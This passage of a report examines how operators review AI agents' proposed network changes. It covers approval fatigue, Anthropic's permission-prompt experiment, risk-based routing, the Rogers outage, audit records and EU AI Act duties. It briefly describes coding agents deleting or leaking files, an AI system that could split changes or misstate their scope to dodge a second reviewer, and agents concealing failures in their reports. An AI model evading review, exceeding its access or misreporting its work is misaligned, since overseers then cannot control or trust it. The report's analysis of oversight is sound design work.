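They could do so because the monitors used a different sound for each level. An approval queue where every request looks the same gives operators no such help. Confirming an alarm quickly also doesn't mean treating the patient correctly, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were genuine.

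The Shanghai hospital is another case in which more alerts did not weaken the response. In April 2024, its pharmacists corrected a rule on children's doses of a nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four such prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. The share of all flagged prescriptions that the hospital stopped rose from 22.1% in March to 40.5% in May, because physicians usually corrected the dose. The new alerts concerned a specific error that was easy to fix. By December, the share had fallen to 32.7%.

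How the software presented a problem also seems to have mattered. The hospital stopped only 0.99% of flagged prescriptions when the physician just received a notice, compared with 54.2% when the physician had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 96.9% when revision was mandatory. Tang and colleagues did not assign these levels at random, so some of the gap probably reflects differences in how serious the errors were. Still, a network company should expect little from a warning that operators can ignore.

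### Security operations centres

Security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's systems for attacks and decide which alerts to investigate, are closer to network operation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces their alert fatigue to a conflict between detection rules that aim to miss as little as possible and the limited capacity of the analysts. A network company faces the same conflict when it decides how readily its AI system should request approval. Requesting approval at the slightest uncertainty will catch more risky changes, but it will leave operators less time to review each one.

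A much-quoted 2023 survey by Vectra AI, a security vendor, reported that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams could not deal with 67% of these and considered 83% to be false. Taken at face value, about 760 alerts a day were real, and a team that chose which alerts to review at random would have missed around 510 of those. According to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, analysts instead learn, reasonably, to skip types of alert that ordinary local activity explains. They can therefore miss an attack that looks like ordinary activity.

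Other figures are far lower than the one from Vectra AI, which sells products that reduce the number of alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) finds no standard benchmark. It gives a median of roughly 100 alerts per day and nearly 1,000 for the largest organisations, although some reports exceed 10,000. At six minutes each, 100 alerts take ten hours, which two analysts can manage, but 4,484 would take 56 people working full eight-hour shifts. A company therefore needs to count its own requests before it can tell whether it has a problem.

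Reliable evidence on how analysts perform under such loads is scarce. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%, and that research in other fields links frequent false alarms and rare real events to poorer human performance. It found few controlled experiments with security analysts.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest experiment on approving an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which sells the automated alternative that did better in the test. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither rate proves that users approve without checking, since most of the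 commands are probably harmless.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan describes the work as a whole, while the user is still deciding what to do. People may also reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous, so the gap doesn't measure fatigue. But it fits the view of Salerno and colleagues that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving more than trust.

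Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A network company that asks its operators for approval too often could end up with similar workarounds, such as a script that approves everything.

To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that checks each action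 and blocks those it considers risky.

| | Dangerous commands, of 1,053 |
| --- | --- |
| Stopped by the testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Stopped by the classifier | 937 (89%) |
| Stopped only by the testers | 6 |
| Stopped only by the classifier | 800 |
| Stopped by neither | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same. Adding human review to the classifier would have stopped only six more of these commands.

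Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but not most of the failures, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Testers who had nothing to lose in an artificial environment may never have read the prompts closely. The decline could also have another cause. People who click through quickly may reach 50 prompts sooner, so the late group may contain more careless testers. Anthropic doesn't say how many people were in each group or whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

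Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or tasks may account for part of the gap.

In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A classifier for network changes could make the same mistake with the 14:10 request, because "keep every link below 90%" looks like permission to move the calls.

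Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include changes to a network company's routers. But its own experiment gives little reason to expect effective review from someone clicking through a long series of prompts. The advice makes sense only if operators have the time and information to review each change properly.

### Approvals in 290 reports of file misuse

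*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to this. User review was a contributing factor in 105 of them.

In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the number of prompts, which can reach the hundreds per session. In 31 reports, the user received a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. At least six reports belong to both groups.

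Even a well-rested user with fewer requests to review could not have seen the danger in an uninformative prompt. The one-line configuration diff for the 14:10 request is uninformative in the same way. Fatigue and uninformative prompts can also reinforce each other, because people have little reason to read prompts that contain no useful information.

The 290 reports can't show how often approvals fail, because people publish dramatic losses and rarely report dangerous commands they caught. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, although the researchers checked its work. High volume doesn't cause every unsafe approval. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved many actions outside their original request, although nobody faced more than 18 prompts.

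### A model in which more review makes things worse

If each review weakens the next one, sending more requests to a person could let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. He assumes that a reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends only on the number of reviews so far:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

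n is the number of reviews and C is the reviewer's capacity. Reliability is 100% up to review C, then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × (45 − 25) = 60% at review 45 and 20% from review 65 onwards.

Turan applied this curve to 125 actions of a coding agent, 83 of which he had labelled dangerous and 42 safe. An AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. He varied the threshold to find what share of actions to send to review so that the fewest dangerous ones got through.

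| Capacity C | Best share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything does worse, as an example with one dangerous request shows. Suppose C is 25 and the dangerous request arrives after 60 harmless ones. The reviewer then catches it, as review 61, with a probability of 1 − 0.02 × 36 = 28%. If the system had sent only 30 of the harmless requests, the dangerous one would be review 31, and the probability would be 88%.

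In this model, harmless requests weaken review only when the reviewer sees them before dangerous ones. A reviewer who could take the riskiest requests first would lose nothing by looking at the harmless ones afterwards. An operator can reorder requests that are already waiting, but can't review a dangerous request earlier if it arrives at the end of the shift.

The simulation contains no measurements of real reviewers, and its conclusion follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan stresses. If reviewers' reliability stayed at 60%, they would have a 60% chance of catching each dangerous action sent to them, so reviewing everything would be best.

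The available evidence supports at most parts of the curve. Anthropic's testers got worse as the prompts accumulated, but they started at about 17%, not 100%. The Swedish staff hardly slowed down for severe alarms, and the New York clinicians' response had no clear relation to their total workload. The formula also leaves out any recovery after a break. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, a much higher share than a network operator would normally see. A company should therefore not copy the 64% figure, although the risk that routine requests use up attention is plausible enough to test.

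### Finding the cause in a company's own records

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises organisations to cap the review load for each reviewer, risk level and period. It also lists figures to track, including approvals per hour, the time spent on each request, the age of the queue and the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch.

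None of these figures is enough alone. An operator who approves a request in ten seconds may be careless or may know that link very well. A request that stays open for 20 minutes may have been reviewed carefully, or the operator may have been on the phone and not reviewed it at all. Missed errors are the only direct evidence that review has weakened.

To find the cause, the company can compare missed errors with the circumstances of each review:

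- If misses increase during a run of similar requests and fall when a different kind arrives, habituation is likely.
- If they increase with hours on shift and fall after a break, tiredness is likely.
- If they increase with the number of alarms and requests open at once, even early in a shift, overload is likely.
- If they are concentrated in requests with little time left, deadline pressure is likely.

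The patterns can overlap, since a major fault late at night could produce all four. Small samples can also mislead. An operator who catches eight of ten errors before a long run of requests and four of ten after it may have been unlucky, so the company would need to combine records from many shifts.

When the load exceeds the maximum, Reid and colleagues want the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. At six minutes each, 200 requests take 20 hours to review, or two and a half eight-hour shifts. A company with one operator on duty would need two more operators or 120 fewer requests.

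## Which changes go to a person, and what that person can do

A company that receives 200 requests per shift but can properly review only 80 has to let some changes go ahead without prior approval. It can choose those changes by risk. It can also change whether the operator approves a single command, a whole plan or a set of limits.

### Four arrangements for one job

Suppose an AI agent has to reduce the load on the direct link by moving 5 Gb/s of file backups to the path through Z. It reads the loads, edits router X1, then edits router Y1, and finally checks the loads again.

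| Arrangement | What the person sees | When the person can still stop harm | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every action | Each command, just before it runs | Before each command | Many requests, none of which shows the combined effect |
| Approval of the whole plan | The purpose and all the steps | Before the first command | The agent departs from the plan, or the network changes |
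| Automatic action within preset limits | The limits, and alerts if something goes wrong | When setting the limits | A limit is missing, or small changes add up |
| Review afterwards | What the agent did and what happened | Only by undoing the change | The damage is permanent |

If the operator has to approve every action, this job generates four requests. Two are for actions that only read data, and the other two show a command without its purpose. If the operator approves the edit on X1 and then takes a phone call before approving the other, the network stays half changed, with backups from X to Y going through Z and those from Y to X still on the direct link.

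A plan shows the purpose and both edits together, so the operator can ask whether the backups should move at all. Claude Code's users also reject plans far more often than single requests. But a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. Software should therefore compare each command with the approved plan and stop at the first difference.

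Preset limits let the company decide once for many changes. It could let the agent move up to 5 Gb/s of backups per change if both paths stay below 90% and no maintenance starts within two hours. The maintenance rule would stop this job at 14:10. Eight changes of 4 Gb/s would each meet the size limit but together put 32 Gb/s on one link, so the company also needs to limit the total moved onto each link per hour.

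Operators can review changes afterwards even at volumes such as T-Mobile's 30,000 antenna adjustments in one storm, by examining a sample the next day and tightening the limits. This suits changes whose harm is small and easy to undo.

The software practitioners studied by Salerno and colleagues combined these approaches. They set limits in advance, watched the agent work and reviewed the results, and how closely they checked depended on risk, trust and time pressure. A network company can decide in advance which approaches to use for each type of change, so that a busy operator doesn't have to decide during a fault.

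### Checkpoints during a task

An operator can also check a long job partway through. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use commercial AI agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

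The researchers built a model that places checkpoints where they minimise the expected total time. In simplified form, the time from one checkpoint to the end of the task is:

expected time = check + chance of no error × remaining time + chance of an error × (search + correction + redoing + remaining time)

The full model calculates the last part separately for each step where the first error could occur, because an early error leaves more to redo. In a task with eight steps of 20 seconds each, an error in step 1 means redoing 160 seconds of work if the person checks only at the end, but 40 seconds if they check after step 2. If the first error is in step 8, the check after step 2 only adds time.

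Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred checkpoints.

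These results cover time and preference, not how many errors people missed, and the experiment did not include approval of every step. The model's assumed success rate for each step was 87.5 to 93%, so only about a third of whole tasks would be free of errors. With a more reliable agent, fewer checkpoints would be needed to save time.

A more important difference is that the simulated agents could always redo a step. On a live network, a mistake can affect customers before the next checkpoint. A network company should therefore place checkpoints based on how much harm a step could do, and include one before any step that can't be undone. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is.

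### Rules that users write themselves

Yan tested whether people are better protected if they write their own rules in advance. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks.

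One group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

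| | Approve every action | AI model decides what to ask | User's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the AI model's selection (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

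The rules left most decisions open because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Only 10 of 35 people chose a "never" rule for private information. That rule would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing useful, but participants could not have known this when they wrote their rules.

The study can't show why this group approved more when asked. Its members saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them, so the approval rates being compared cover different sets of actions. Yan also recruited extra people only for this group, although the result was similar without them. Some of the "unrequested" actions were arguably helpful. Among people asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight.

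Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so operators' sense of control is a poor guide to how much protection an arrangement provides. Asking the operator can also be less cautious than blocking an action. If the AI model in the experiment had blocked the ten actions it sent to users, it would have stopped all seven unrequested ones, along with three that the tasks required.

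Unlike these participants, network engineers can test a rule on last year's changes before using it. If the rule would have sent 90% of those changes to an operator, it needs narrower conditions.

### The dispute over fewer approvals

Anthropic makes the strongest empirical case for fewer approvals, and it also sells the coding agent that would be interrupted less. In its own test, its classifier stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did. Turan's simulation of reviewer fatigue also supports fewer approvals. Vendors such as Extreme Networks sell more automation if customers trust it, and automation saves network companies labour and helps them repair faults faster.

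The opposing case comes from Mitchell and Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi of Data & Society, a research institute. They argue that current agents leave people to approve prompts without the means to judge them, and they apply Bainbridge's warning about lost skills to AI agents. They also warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces weak oversight. For example, if a network company trained its AI system on past approvals, each careless approval of a bad proposal would teach the system that the proposal was good.

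Their position paper relies on decades of research on automation, newer studies of AI use and developers' own accounts, but doesn't test any remedy on network operators.

Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that long series of prompts work badly. Its answer is to give most of the decisions to another model. Mitchell and colleagues instead want developers to add pauses and displays that help people regain an overview, and companies to rotate reviewers and preserve their skills.

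The dispute is about how well operators will review the rare dangerous change once they stop approving routine ones. They may review it better because they have more time, or worse because they are out of practice. A company can help operators stay in practice by setting aside some of the saved time for practice reviews. If automation removes 120 six-minute reviews, it frees 12 hours, and one of those hours is enough for ten practice reviews of the same length.

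### From five factors to a risk level

To decide which changes to automate, the company needs a risk level for each one. Cui and colleagues derive it from factors such as these five:

- scope of impact, meaning how much of the network the change affects
- operation type, such as adding, changing or deleting a setting
- policy sensitivity, meaning how strict the rules are for the affected services
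- the AI system's confidence score
- how often the company has had to roll back such changes

They give no scale or weights. A simple method is to rate each factor from 1 (low) to 3 (high). For the 14:10 request, that could look like this:

| Factor | In the request | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope of impact | Edits 40 routers and changes the traffic of ten | 3 |
| Operation type | Changes a setting in a shared template | 2 |
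| Policy sensitivity | Breaks the voice limit and opens a route around a filter | 3 |
| Confidence score | 90 out of 100 | 1 |
| Rollback history | 2 of 50 similar changes rolled back | 1 |

Averaging the ratings gives 2, or medium risk, because the model's confidence and a good rollback history offset the change's wide effects. Taking the highest rating gives 3, or high risk. The earlier rule that confidence scores cannot lower the risk level then applies to rollback history too.

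A good record is weaker evidence than it looks. A type of change that fails one time in five will still succeed five times in a row about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The record is also of little use for judging a different kind of change.

### The Rogers outage of July 2022

A risk rating based partly on past success contributed to one of Canada's largest network failures. On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the network company Rogers lost mobile, internet and telephone services, and many could not reach emergency services. Rogers took about 26 hours to restore service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for the Canadian regulator, CRTC, explains the failure, which did not involve an AI recommendation.

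Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases. During the sixth, staff deleted a filter from some routers to tidy up their configuration. The filter had limited the routes these routers passed to the core. Without it, a flood of routes overloaded the core routers, which had no limit on how many they would accept, and they crashed within minutes.

Rogers rated the first change in the series as high risk and later ones as medium. Its algorithm then rated the sixth phase as low risk because it factored in the success of earlier changes. The low rating meant that staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory, get higher-level approval or examine it more closely. Xona Partners concludes that such a routing change should be rated high risk and tested in a laboratory first.

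The published report doesn't give the algorithm's formula, but the weakness is clearly that earlier phases could succeed without showing anything about the effect of deleting this filter.

A high rating might not have prevented the outage. Rogers audited its changes and still missed the error, so a senior manager might have missed it too. A laboratory test would have been more likely to catch it, provided the test network carried enough routes to cause an overload. A limit on the core routers could have prevented the crash regardless of who approved the change.

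Finding the cause took about 14 hours, partly because engineers could not reach the routers remotely. Rogers had also made several changes that night, which contributed to a wrong diagnosis. Xona Partners recommends that other network companies limit the number of changes in one maintenance period and have different teams, such as engineering and operations, audit those changes.

Rogers has since introduced a new risk algorithm and more laboratory tests. CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter from the regulator to Rogers, accepts Xona's finding that the company's measures addressed the cause.

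### An illustrative routing table

The table below illustrates how the invented company could route its changes. Each company would have to set its own limits.

| Proposed change | Risk level | Who decides | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move up to 5 Gb/s of backups per link and hour, within all limits | Low | Software, and an operator reviews a sample afterwards | Not applicable |
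| Filter attack traffic to one customer for 15 minutes | Medium, urgent | Software applies the filter and alerts an operator | The filter expires |
| Move voice calls within the delay limit | Medium | One operator, before the change | The request goes to the shift leader |
| Edit a template that 40 routers use | High | Two reviewers, then a staged rollout | The change does not go ahead |
| Delete a routing filter near the core | High, whatever the record | Two reviewers from different teams, after a laboratory test | The change does not go ahead |
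| Any change with old data or unknown scope | Unknown | Nobody until the system supplies the missing data | The request expires |

The 14:10 request first returns to the system for a new load reading. If the system proposes the same change again, automatic checks should reject it for breaking the voice and load limits. A corrected template edit would still go to two reviewers.

The requests that remain take longer to review. Suppose the table removes 120 of the 200 requests, and ten of the other 80 need two reviewers for 15 minutes each. Those ten take 300 minutes, and the other 70 take 420 minutes at six minutes each. The total is 720 minutes, or one and a half shifts, which is still too much for one operator.

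### What the reviewer can do besides approve

A reviewer who can only accept or refuse may approve a flawed change because refusing leaves the original problem unsolved. Cui and colleagues also let the operator modify or defer a change, but they do not specify when to require a second approval or how to support requests for more evidence.

A rejected proposal should not come back under a new number unless something relevant has changed. The rejection also needs a next step, because rejecting the reroute leaves the direct link at 92%. The operator could ask for another proposal, assign the problem to a colleague or decide to leave the link alone.

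An operator who modifies a change can introduce new errors. Looking at the 14:17 reading of 70 Gb/s, the operator might halve the reroute to 15 Gb/s and expect 85 Gb/s on the path through Z. By 14:22 the path carries 75 Gb/s, so the total would be 90 Gb/s. If the edited template still moves 32 Gb/s from the eight other routers, the total would be 122 Gb/s. The draft by Cui and colleagues requires a syntax check for configurations the LLM generates but not for the operator's edits. A modified change should go through every check again.

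A deferral needs a stated end, such as the next load reading or the completion of maintenance. The system should then calculate a new proposal from current data instead of returning the old one.

A request for evidence should start a measurement or a test. If the operator asks whether the backup for city W still works, the answer should come from a simulation of the failed link, not from more text by the LLM. Asking also should not hurt the operator's performance figures, since a company that rewards fast decisions discourages such questions.

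A second reviewer helps most if the two people make different mistakes. The operator in the earlier example approved 30 of 50 wrong proposals, or 60%. If a second reviewer also misses 60%, and does so independently of the first, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so 18 wrong proposals get through. But if each reviewer rejects 4% of the 950 good proposals, requiring both approvals raises the number of good proposals rejected from 38 to about 74.

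If both reviewers lack the same fact, such as the voice limit, the second adds nothing. In Skitka's flight experiment, a second person in the cockpit did not reduce errors. The second reviewer should therefore have different knowledge and decide before seeing the first reviewer's decision.

Reviewers also need a way to stop a change that has already started. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing AI agents. Stopping the commands may not be enough on a network. If only the first of two edits has been made, the software must either undo it or complete the second.

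### When nobody answers

Cui and colleagues don't specify what the system should do by default when nobody answers a request. For most changes that need prior approval, it should leave the network as it is and alert someone else. The Shanghai hospital's software instead let unanswered prescriptions through.

Approving unanswered requests by default also creates a security problem, because an attacker who could flood the queue might get a harmful change applied without review. Cui and colleagues warn that too many tasks or automatic triggers can overload the AI system and delay the response to an incident, and they suggest rate limits and quotas.

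For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This saves clicks, but an operator who is away from the screen can't cancel, so the countdown is suitable only for changes the company would accept without review.

### Emergencies in which waiting also does harm

Suppose an attack costs a company €2,000 per minute and review takes six minutes. The AI system proposes a filter that has a 90% chance of stopping the attack at once. Otherwise, the attack continues and the filter blocks paying customers, which costs another €5,000 per minute until the operator removes it.

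cost of waiting = 6 × 2,000 = €12,000

expected cost of acting at once = 0.1 × 6 × (2,000 + 5,000) = €4,200

Applying the filter first and reviewing it afterwards is cheaper here. Reviewing first becomes cheaper if the harm to customers exceeds €18,000 per minute, which is plausible if the filter could block emergency calls. The calculation also assumes that the 90% figure is accurate and that the operator looks at the filter within six minutes.

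A company can prepare for such cases by approving a few emergency measures in advance. Each should be narrow, expire automatically and alert an operator as soon as it starts. The operator then decides whether to extend it. Expiry also does harm if the attack is still going on, so an unanswered alert should go to a second person before the measure expires.

People can use emergency rules to avoid normal review, so someone outside the team should check afterwards whether each emergency was real.

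### Skill, independence and separation of duties

A person with all these powers still needs to understand the change. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also rely too much on AI when working just outside their own field, for example when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. An expert in radio networks may be a weak reviewer of core routing changes. The table that assigns changes to reviewers should therefore take into account each reviewer's field as well as their seniority.

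Independence is harder to arrange because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the user of an agent has to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. An operator facing an alarm wants it to stop, so a reroute that stops it looks attractive. For high-risk changes, at least one reviewer should have no responsibility for closing the alarm and no target for how fast changes go through.

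The AI system also needs to be separate from the controls on its proposals. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at the equipment maker Nokia, distinguish three levels of authority. A system's output can remain advice, require human approval, or take effect automatically within an authorised scope. In their view, better analysis alone doesn't justify a higher level, which also depends on what the company running the network can verify and what it has authorised.

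The AI system should have no password that lets it change a router directly. Separate software should calculate the risk level, choose the reviewer and execute exactly what that person approved. If the AI system rated the risk of its own changes, it could describe a template edit as a change to two routers and avoid the second reviewer. It could also avoid review, even unintentionally, by splitting one large change into many small ones, so the software has to combine related changes before rating their risk.

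### Does formal approval make systems more stable?

The value of formal approval is uncertain even for changes that people propose. In 2019, DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, found no evidence that formal approval by a senior manager or an outside board was linked to fewer failed changes. Teams that required such approval also tended to deliver software more slowly. DORA recommends review by colleagues, supported by automated tests.

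The surveys rely on teams' reports about themselves and can't establish cause. A company with fragile systems may add approvals because its changes often fail. Software teams can often release a correction quickly, while a bad routing change may cut engineers off from the equipment they need to repair. Google, which runs the research, sells cloud services to software teams.

The Rogers outage doesn't settle the question either. The low rating let the change skip both higher approval and a laboratory test, so nobody can tell which would have caught the error. A manager who saw only a request to tidy up old configuration would have had little reason to refuse it. A realistic test could have shown the core routers crashing, and an engineer who knew those routers might have asked what the filter was for.

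## Records, legal duties and tests of whether review works

Suppose the operator approves the original 14:10 request at 14:20, while the approval screen still shows the 55 Gb/s reading from 14:02 for the path through Z. A few minutes later, calls between X and Y start to fail. The next morning, an investigator finds a 70 Gb/s reading for that path in the telemetry database, taken at 14:17. Unless the system saved what the screen displayed, the investigator can't find out that the operator was shown the older reading, and it will look as if the operator ignored a clear warning.

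### What the record has to contain

An audit record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. It has to contain the evidence as the operator saw it, because a later database query returns what the company knows by then. It also needs the AI system's original output, because running the same LLM again may produce a different answer, and the vendor may have replaced the model since. Cui and colleagues want the system to record the model, the prompt template and the version of any adapter, a small add-on that adapts the model to one task.

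Software outside the AI agent should write the record. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their reasoning or concealed failures in their reports.

The table compares what an investigator would need with the two parts of the draft by Cui and colleagues.

| Content | For the 14:10 request | Text of the draft | Data model in the appendix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
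| Evidence as shown, with the time of each reading | Path through Z: 55 Gb/s, read at 14:02 | Input data, but not the screen | No field |
| Model and prompt versions | The versions in use at 14:10 | Yes | No field |
| Validation results | Syntax and access passed, loads calculated for 2 of 40 routers | Named as a need, without details | No field |
| Scope and risk level | 40 routers, high | Risk level only | No field |
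| Decision | Approved at 14:20, with the operator's name | Yes, including "defer" | Yes, without "defer" |
| Reason | "Direct link nearly full" | Only for corrections | No field |
| Executed command and result | One line on 40 routers, in effect at 14:22 | Command only | Only the operator's edited version, if there is one |

The appendix falls well short of what the text requires. Its data model stores the task number, configuration, confidence score, operator, action and time, but has no field for the risk level, which the text makes a mandatory part of the record. It also has no "defer" action, so an operator who wants to wait for a new load reading has to record a rejection or nothing. The company's statistics would then count a sensible request for better data as a refusal, or miss it.

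The model has other, less obvious weaknesses. Every field is optional, so a record with no operator and no time would be valid. The model has room for only one decision, so it can't include a second reviewer's decision or an approval that follows a deferral. Every field is also writable, so someone could alter a decision after an outage unless access rules prevent it. These problems are easy to fix in an unfinished draft, but a company building a review system today should follow the draft's text rather than its appendix.

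A complete record is useful to attackers too, since it holds router settings and shows which weaknesses the company knows about. Cui and colleagues list audit records among the assets that need protection. The software should remove passwords before storing a configuration, and it should add corrections as new entries instead of overwriting old ones.

### Why a recorded click proves little

The entry "approved, 14:20" looks the same whether the operator compared the voice delay with its limit or clicked after two seconds. A high approval rate can likewise result from careful review or no review at all.

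More detailed logging narrows down what the operator may have checked. The software can record when the operator opened the request, which sources they opened and how long each stayed on the screen. If nobody opened the load reading, nobody checked its age through that link. But an operator may open a page without reading it, or leave a source unopened because they have just looked at the path on another screen.

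Requiring operators to give a reason is useful if the reason refers to the particular change. An operator who writes "Voice stays on the direct link, checked with the night shift" would probably have thought about voice traffic. But most operators under pressure will type "OK", and they are likely to tick a box labelled "I have verified this change" just as automatically. In Skitka's flight experiment, an instruction to verify each recommendation made no significant difference to errors.

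Logs also become less useful once a company uses them to judge people, because operators who know that their manager counts opened links will open them to raise the count. For these reasons, the record can show what an operator had the chance to see, but a test is needed to find out whether operators notice faults.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law and sets requirements for the human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, meaning the firm that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

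- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

The last point is harder on a network than it sounds, since stopping an agent between two edits can leave the network half changed.

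The AI Act's provision on automation bias calls only for awareness of it, which reduced one kind of error but not the other in Skitka's experiment. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also points out that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

Here the deployer would be the network company. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

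Deployers have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a network, where a reroute can remove a backup path that nobody needs until a link fails a year later. The duty covers only logs that the AI system generates, so if separate software displays the approval screen, its records may fall outside the rule even though they matter most for judging the review.

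IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies not to treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It considers the following to be evidence: a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### When a network AI system counts as high-risk

These duties may not apply to most systems that recommend network changes. According to a summary by the Austrian regulator RTR, Annex III of the Act covers AI systems used as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. The classification therefore depends on the definition of a safety component, which the EU changed in July 2026.

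The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Under two new paragraphs, which the Future of Life Institute reprints in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation are not safety components, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, even if the first rule would otherwise exclude it.

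Under the Commission's draft guidelines, AI used for routing falls well outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the draft. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but systems that optimise a network, predict its load or manage trouble tickets are not, because they have no direct safety function. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the same draft, adds that systems used only for cybersecurity are also excluded. It lists another condition for high-risk status, that the state has designated the company as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

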